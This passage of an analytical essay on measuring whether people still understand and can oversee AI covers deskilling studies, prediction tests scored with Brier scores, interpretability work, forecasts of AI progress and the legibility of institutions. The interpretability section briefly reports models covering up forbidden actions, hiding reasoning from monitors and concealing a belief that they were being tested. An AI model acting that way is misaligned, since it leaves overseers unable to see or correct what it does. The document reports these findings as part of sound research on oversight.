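Other parts of nuclear licensing transfer less well to AI. The physics of a reactor is well understood and its design changes slowly, so examiners know the right answers and can reuse much of that knowledge each year. AI researchers don't agree on why their models behave as they do, and the code around a model may change every day. A nuclear licence also belongs to one person, who must be competent alone, while a comprehension audit lets a team pool its knowledge. Pooling suits research better than a control room at night,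 because researchers usually have time to call a colleague.

### What people learn when AI does the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on 52 software developers learning Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could explain the main concepts, read code and find bugs.

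Developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, and one that large would arise by chance roughly 1 percent of the time. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, but everyone in it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

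The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill a person most needs to supervise AI-written code. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it how the code worked, and they averaged 86 percent. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able.

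Everyone took the quiz right after a single session, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month. The participants were freelancers who were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could. An employee who expected to maintain the code for years might have taken more care. The experiment also shows people failing to acquire understanding, which is different from experts losing understanding they already have.

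Anyone planning an unaided check needs a way to make sure that people don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, on a different recruitment platform, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to change platforms and record screens. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports something similar on a much larger scale, using ten years of records from the mathematics teaching software ALEKS. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9 percent relative to what earlier trends and less exposed graph problems would suggest. In placement tests, the corresponding change in response times disappeared when someone supervised the students.

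### Longer studies of students

Most other unaided checks also involve learners. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) followed 153 students in a course on mathematical proofs, some of whom were randomly chosen to get earlier access to an AI tutor. It reports that early access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points. On a midterm without AI, those students averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be chance. A teacher who saw only the homework scores would have thought the tutor was helping students learn.

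Larger and longer studies are less conclusive about cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Nobody assigned them to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed in other ways. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people's unaided accuracy just after using AI declined from week to week, but the study had no comparison group without AI. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they were using it, and that they were neither better nor worse afterwards.

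Randomised experiments can establish cause, but they usually last only minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports on 1,222 people who worked on arithmetic or reading tasks. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, those who lost access to it did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. Some of this effect may be temporary annoyance at losing the tool halfway through.

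The most consistent result is that people's performance with AI poorly predicts their performance without it. There is much less evidence that months or years of AI use make people less capable, and nearly all of it comes from people who were still learning.

### Skills that people already have

Colonoscopy provides some of the few measurements of experienced professionals. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that used the system only on some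 dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI system arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall reflects a loss of skill, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of the 648 patients.

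The patients may have changed, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

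Another figure in the study raises the same doubt. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had suggested that such systems raise the rate by about 8 points. The doctors may have lost enough skill to cancel out the benefit, or something else may have lowered their detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer a third possibility, that the earlier trials overstated the benefit because the doctors in them were already performing worse on days without AI.

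A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
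|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, although the two studies counted different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they might have improved over that time anyway, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

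Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Most people who oversee AI systems will keep using them, so the Polish conditions are more relevant to them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so there is little evidence from medicine as a whole.

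The Polish trial shows how an employer could test people without AI help during their ordinary work. A benefits agency could switch off its fraud flags on randomly chosen days and have experts decide a sample of those days' claims again. It could then compare the caseworkers' accuracy with a record from before the system arrived to see whether they had got worse. The drawback is that the agency might miss more mistakes on the days without flags.

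### Asking people how well they understand

A questionnaire would be much cheaper than any of this, but people tend to overrate their own understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants rated themselves lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

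A manager who says in a survey that she understands her fraud system is giving the first kind of rating. AI may make the illusion worse, because its fluent explanations are always available and easy to mistake for one's own knowledge. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. On the hardest of four mathematical problems in the last survey, 47.8 percent of answers were right, but confidence was 34.6 points higher. Only 23 people took part in that survey. They were free to use AI and there was no comparison group without it, so the study can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

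Self-reports have some value. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers with AI correctly said that they had learned less. People may be able to tell that they are learning less without knowing how much they have missed. An organisation that can only run a questionnaire could ask staff to write a short explanation of their system before rating their understanding of it. This should make the ratings more accurate, and the organisation could mark a sample of the explanations.

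### Reading conversation logs

AI companies hold records of what hundreds of millions of people ask their systems, far more than any examiner could question. Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations for *Who's in Charge?* from one week of such records, in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower its user:

- Reality distortion, where the AI could lead someone to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
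- Value judgement distortion, where someone hands moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion, where someone leaves decisions that depend on their values to the AI, such as what to write to a partner.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest, from none to severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Signs that the harm had happened were rarer still. People appeared to have acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and to have taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018 percent. These two figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice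 may never tell it.

The study also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Vulnerability was the most common condition rated severe, at about one conversation in 300. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason not to rely on people to report the problem.

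None of these rates measures comprehension. The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent, and below 1 percent in software development. Yet when Shen and Tamkin studied software development, they found that people with AI learned much less. A developer who has Claude write a program keeps their beliefs and values intact but may be unable to explain the program, so the low rate doesn't show that a company's engineers understand their code.

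Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched logs of more than 84,000 conversations about money and health for signs that people were struggling to understand. They looked for repeated requests and for questions that followed a misunderstanding. Both were more common when people were trying to learn something and less common when they were looking up a fact. The researchers treat them as signs of difficulty, not direct measures of it. More of these signs could even accompany better comprehension, because someone who keeps asking for clarification may end up understanding the answer, and someone who pastes it into a report unread leaves no sign of difficulty.

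*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the limits of two kinds of evidence. Usage logs cover huge numbers of people, mostly skilled workers, but don't show whether anyone's knowledge has changed. Controlled studies can measure that change, but they mostly test students and novices and can't follow what people do at work over years. An employer could combine the two by testing a sample of its staff without AI help and, with their consent, comparing the scores with their logs. Shen and Tamkin did this on a small scale with screen recordings, which showed that some developers had questioned the assistant about its code and others had only pasted it in.

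## Scoring experts' predictions of what systems will do

Predictions are easier to mark than oral examinations, where auditors have to judge how good an answer is and may disagree. If the head of a fraud unit predicts what her system will do with a claim it hasn't processed yet, auditors can check her prediction against the system's output. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how accurately a person can predict a system's output for a given input.

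Two kinds of test measure how well a person can predict a system's behaviour. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the system's output, and predicts how the output would change if the input changed. For example, a caseworker might look at a refused application and say whether the system would have approved it if the applicant had answered the agency's last letter. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what oversight requires, because understanding a system includes being able to say what would change its behaviour. The agency can also check the caseworker's answer by running the system on the altered file, which it couldn't do with a human official, who would remember the original.

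### Running and scoring the test

A benefits agency could run the test like this:

1. Draw cases at random from recent work that the experts haven't seen, and make altered copies of some of them for the counterfactual questions.
2. Have each expert write down a probability for every case before anyone sees the output. As in an unaided check, the experts work without AI help.
3. Run the system, score the forecasts, and compare them with a simple baseline that takes no understanding to produce.
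4. Repeat the test every year with fresh cases, since experts remember old ones and the system may have changed.

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, their mean squared error:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the system approves the case and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose the system approves 90 percent of cases. Someone who forecasts 90 percent every time is off by 0.1 on nine cases in ten and by 0.9 on the tenth, and scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. That looks impressive, but a person could do it without opening a file. If an expert scores 0.06, her skill relative to this baseline is

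skill = 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.09 = 1/3

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse. Suppose an expert predicts the outcomes of 1,000 cases, of which the system refuses 100. She gives 100 of the cases a 38 percent chance of approval, and the system refuses 62 of them. She gives the other 900 a 96 percent chance, and the system refuses 38. Her Brier score is 0.06, which is a skill of one third. She has a fair sense of which cases the system will refuse, but more than a third of its refusals are in cases she thought were very likely to be approved.

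Tracking the raw score over time can mislead because the baseline changes with the system's approval rate. If that rate rises from 90 to 95 percent the next year, the baseline falls from 0.09 to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so an expert whose score goes from 0.06 to 0.045 seems to have improved by a quarter. But her skill, the percentage by which her score improves on the baseline, has dropped from 33 to about 5 percent.

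The expert's measured skill also depends on the baseline. If a one-line rule such as "the system refuses anyone who missed a deadline" scores 0.065 and the expert scores 0.06, the expert's skill relative to that rule is only 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.065, or about 8 percent. For counterfactual questions, the natural baseline is to predict that the output won't change, which is right 80 percent of the time if the output changes in a fifth of the pairs.

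### Whether a model's explanations help people predict it

An organisation might hope that its staff will learn to predict a language model by reading the model's explanations of its answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes/no question, the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and a follow-up question, and predicted how the model would answer the follow-up. They then saw the model's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

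The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance in a sample this small.

The choice of follow-up questions made far more difference than the explanations did:

| Change to the original question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
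|---|---|---|
| Replace a quantity word ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Add relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Let GPT-4 write a variant | 46% | 47% |
| Reverse an assumption ("if there were no king but a president") | 36% | 40% |

An examiner could report that people predict GPT-4 well, or that they do worse than a coin toss, depending on which type of question the examiner chose. A yearly test therefore needs the same mix of question types each time, even though the questions are new.

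The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the model went on to apply. One volunteer read that a national programme gives free lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the model's answer about which pupils are guaranteed a lunch. Other explanations misled readers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth found that readers sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail like this, which had no bearing on the model's next answer.

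In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do something. A prediction test measures usefulness. Hong and Roth note that a model's explanation can pass such a test without faithfully describing what happened inside the model.

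### Predicting a chatbot from one's own instructions

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested how well people predict the behaviour of a chatbot they have set up themselves. Eighty Americans each designed a chatbot to give emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. They also predicted how strongly the prompt would bring out traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user.

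The prompt writers misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They overestimated how much empathy, encouragement and honesty their prompts would produce, and underestimated sycophancy. Their largest error was to underestimate how serious the chatbot would be. Still, for every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to have written prompts that produced more of it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

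Even that conclusion is uncertain, because Karny and colleagues calculated the chatbots' "actual" traits from activations, the numbers inside a small model (Llama-3.2-3B) as it processed each prompt, rather than from the chatbots' conversations. They had checked these scores against prompts that another AI system wrote to express each trait at a set level. The match was close for some traits but weak for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. They also had to convert people's ratings to the same scale as the internal scores, and they acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look too extreme. The choice of scale affects the correlations less than it affects measures of how far predictions were too high or too low. A more direct test would be to have people predict the chatbot's reply to a particular message, and then send the message.

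Just over half of the participants saw a chart of the internal scores before they chatted. They rated it very helpful, and afterwards trusted their chatbot somewhat more than the other participants did (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7). But trust had changed by about the same amount in both groups over the session, so the chart may not have been the cause. The chart did not make people more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour, or lead them to revise their prompts more often. Participants predicted the traits before the chart appeared, so the study did not test whether seeing it would make their predictions more accurate.

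### Letting AI do the predicting

Human volunteers are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models in their place. When Hong and Roth tried this, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, averaged over the explanations of three models. For people, the gain was 2 points. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A company that relied on the AI judge would overestimate how much its explanations help people.

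In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined why AI predictors mislead. They had language models predict the outputs of small classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50 percent.

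On several sets of texts, the AI predictors scored above 70 percent when they had only the category names and a description of the task, with no explanation and none of the classifier's past outputs. To score that high, they must have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Most likely, they classified the texts themselves and got many of the same ones wrong.

Explanations then made little difference to the AI predictors' scores. To explain how a classifier recognised dentists' biographies, one method produced words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another produced "scholarship" and "professor", which pointed away from dentists. The predictors scored 71.2 percent with either explanation. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

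Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" did not solve the problem. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for. It beat every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. The explanations mattered more on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. The AI predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, and larger ones might behave differently. But a high score from any AI predictor would not be evidence that a person can predict what the classifier will do.

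People can take the same shortcut. Suppose a caseworker and her system each decide 95 percent of applications correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If she predicts the system's decisions by deciding each case herself, she will be right about 90 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) without knowing anything about how it works. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the system got wrong. An agency testing people should do the same, because her method would fail on nearly all of those cases. The agency would then have to recalculate the baseline for the new mix, since a set with equal numbers of approvals and refusals has a baseline of 0.25 instead of 0.09.

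### Good predictions without understanding

Someone can also predict a system's decisions by rote. A clerk who has watched a system for years may know that it refuses applications from a certain postcode, but not why. She would score well until the agency retrained the system, but she could not help establish whether the refusals were justified. Even someone who predicted every refusal could wrongly believe that each one was right.

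Some scores are high only because the cases are routine. When a follow-up question was nearly the same as the original, many of Hong and Roth's volunteers did well by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. An expert who predicts a system's decisions on 1,000 ordinary applications may never see the unusual one that matters, and if she did, getting it wrong would barely change her average score.

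People can also understand a system and still fail to predict it. A meteorologist who knows how storms form can't say whether it will rain on a particular street in three weeks. Language models often involve deliberate randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. If a system approves a borderline application in 70 of 100 runs, the best possible forecast is 70 percent, which gives an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The agency can estimate this limit by running each case several times. If the best possible score over the whole test were 0.05, an expert who scored 0.06 against a baseline of 0.09 would have achieved three quarters of the possible improvement.

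A poor score on a stable, predictable system is fairly strong evidence that someone doesn't understand it, while a good score is weaker evidence that they do. The agency can make a good score stronger evidence by testing people soon after an update, when rote knowledge is out of date, and by having them give a reason for each counterfactual prediction before they see the result. It could also ask about the system's settings, because if the head of the fraud unit can say which claims would change when she makes the system stricter, she knows something she can use to control it.

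### How much researchers can see inside a model

Predicting by rote would be less worrying if specialists could look inside a system and see why it behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers try to do this for neural networks, and Anthropic's team long aimed for a complete account of how its models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team had shifted over the past year towards research that can help with safety now or within about 18 months.

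Part of the reason is that models have started to misbehave in ways that need explaining, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also worries that a model's written reasoning will become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who predict a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning may therefore get worse at it as the model improves. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team had already given up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of more practical goals.

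The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings.

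The training rewards descriptions that a second model can use, but people may not interpret them correctly. Poché and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness. Testing whether people can use the descriptions to predict what the model does next would help show how serious this weakness is. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

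Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in very large models, and that earlier researchers mistook fixable design problems for an inherent tangle. In a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of the units he examined had one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but points out that the 90 percent isn't comparable with the much lower earlier figures. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing what billions of them will do together. Here too, researchers could test how much they have learned by predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without their account of its neurons.

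### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting AI progress is a separate skill from understanding current systems. An official may understand the system in her office and be wrong about what next year's systems will do, or the reverse. But organisations plan their oversight around the capabilities they expect, and if those arrive early, the reviewers, tests and rules won't be ready.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts included computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and think tanks. The median expert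 gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Little more than a year after the forecast, in November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, 60 percent holds up reasonably well, with a Brier score of 0.4² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. It does much worse on timing, because spreading that 60 percent evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about a 5 percent chance of it happening so soon. A forecast with a distant deadline can therefore earn a decent score and still be of little use to people who have to prepare for the event.

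Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more of these forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel himself, found that his own estimates were higher than most people's and usually still too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
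| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

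AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public did, so knowing the field evidently helped. Murphy and colleagues had noted that the panel expected far less than AI company leaders were warning of. Todd thinks those leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

Some people expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to roughly 75 percent in July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects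 on GDP or employment.

The five misses in the table shouldn't count as separate failures. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says his early forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who underestimated the speedup in this way would have forecast too low on nearly every benchmark. Todd also says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. If others did the same, experts may be slow to notice a change in the technology but able to catch up with it. Asking the same people the same question again would help show whether this is true. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the panel did so.

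Future panels will also need to know whether their members used AI. In tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An expert who copies an AI system's forecast could now score about as well as a professional without knowing why the forecast was right.

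## Checking whether institutions can be explained and corrected

Even if experts can predict how each of an institution's systems will behave, a person the institution has treated badly may be unable to find out why. Suppose one system at a benefits agency flags a claimant and another calculates what she owes. A debt collector's software then sets her repayments, a credit agency's model lowers her score, and a lender's system refuses her a loan. If an examiner could trace each of these five steps 90 percent of the time, and failures to trace them were independent, the examiner could trace the whole chain only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). With ten steps, the figure would be 35 percent.

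Institutional legibility is how far outsiders can find out who or what made an institution's decision, and on what grounds. The claimant, or a judge or journalist looking into her case, should be able to find out both, as well as who can change the decision. An explanation is of little use to her if nobody she can reach has the power to act on it.

### Reconstructing a sample of decisions

An independent examiner, such as a national audit office, can measure legibility by trying to answer the three questions for a random sample of decisions. The examiner works from the institution's records and has a fixed time for each case, perhaps a day. Without a time limit, the result would depend mostly on how long the examiner was willing to search.

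The examiner also has to check the answers, because an official can write down a plausible reason after the decision. The examiner can check the grounds by rerunning the version of the system that made the decision and seeing whether the stated reason affects the result. They can also check who can change the system by asking the named official to alter a setting in a test copy.

Suppose that in a sample of 100 decisions, the examiner can identify the system and its version in 90 cases, the grounds for the decision in 60, and someone who can change the outcome in 70. All three answers are available in 50 cases, so the agency's score is 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 60. The separate figures help the agency decide what to fix. The grounds may be missing because the agency overwrites old versions of its model, or there may be no one who can change the outcome because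 the agency signed a contract that lets only the supplier change the settings.

A human office wouldn't score 100 percent either, because caseworkers forget their reasons and files go missing. If the old files survive, the examiner should run the same test on decisions from before the agency adopted AI. A score of 50 percent with AI would be an improvement if the agency scored 30 percent before.

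### Public registers

An outsider can't ask about a system without knowing that it exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020, and several governments have followed. The indicator is the share of a government's deployed systems that appear on its register, which is hard to calculate because nobody has a list of the unregistered systems.

An auditor can estimate what share of an institution's AI systems appear on its register by checking a second source, such as procurement records. If those records list 60 AI systems and 20 of them are on the register, coverage is about 33 percent. This assumes that the procured systems are typical. Tools that staff built themselves, or that arrived in an update to ordinary office software, are probably missing from both lists, so the true figure may be lower.

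Making registration compulsory doesn't ensure that it happens. The British government told central departments in February 2024 that they had to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but only 33 had been published by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored mandatory registration in a May 2026 deal. The database's entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't read.

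Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among the US states building inventories of AI systems, impact assessments or rules on human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, welcomes these measures but warns that an agency can disclose a system, assess it and assign a reviewer who merely approves what it produces. An inventory entry helps identify what made a decision but rarely shows the reasons for a particular decision.

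### How long an explanation takes

When an institution fails badly, outsiders can time how long it takes to explain the failure in a way others accept. It helps to record both when someone inside could first explain the failure and when the public received an official account. If insiders need months, the institution is probably hard to understand. If they know quickly but the public waits for years, the delay comes from secrecy or unwillingness rather than a loss of understanding.

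| Case | When insiders knew of the problem | Official public account | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "flash crash", 6 May 2010 | Only after months of investigation | 30 September 2010 | Complexity |
| Robodebt, Australia, from 2015 | 2014, before it began | July 2023 | Unwillingness |
| Dutch childcare benefits, mainly 2005–2019 | March 2017 at the latest | December 2020 | Secrecy and unwillingness, with some complexity |
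| Strike on a school in Minab, 28 February 2026 | Within hours, in part | None by late November 2026 | Secrecy, probably unwillingness |

In the flash crash, American share indices that were already down by about 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Staff at the two federal market regulators took 147 days to publish their account. They traced the fall to a fund company's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly traded them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so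 the fund company's program sold faster.

Each program did roughly what its owner designed it to do, and people could have understood any of them separately. The investigators needed months because the cause lay in how the programs interacted, and because no single record covered orders on every exchange. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered exchanges to build such a record.

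Those 147 days may not have produced an agreed explanation. In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, and alleged that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. The regulators' 2010 report hadn't mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but economists still disagree about how large a part they played. Any end date is therefore provisional. A sensible rule is to stop counting days when independent experts who have seen the records accept the explanation, and to start again if new evidence overturns it.

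Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare, was far simpler. It estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing the annual income in her tax records by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, so the system would calculate that she owed money.

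Government lawyers advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging didn't comply with the law. The government didn't concede the point in court until November 2019, and a royal commission published the full story in July 2023. Many people who received debt notices couldn't work out where the figures came from. But officials had an explanation before the first notice went out, so a measure that counted those years as lost understanding would be badly wrong.

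The Dutch case is more mixed. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and often demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked these applications had no information about why the model had scored an application as risky.

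It doesn't explain most of the delay, though. People had written the harsh repayment rules and chosen to enforce them. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote that the office had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the families. Her memo became public only in the autumn of 2020, shortly before a parliamentary committee published its findings. The government resigned the following month.

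### The strike on Minab

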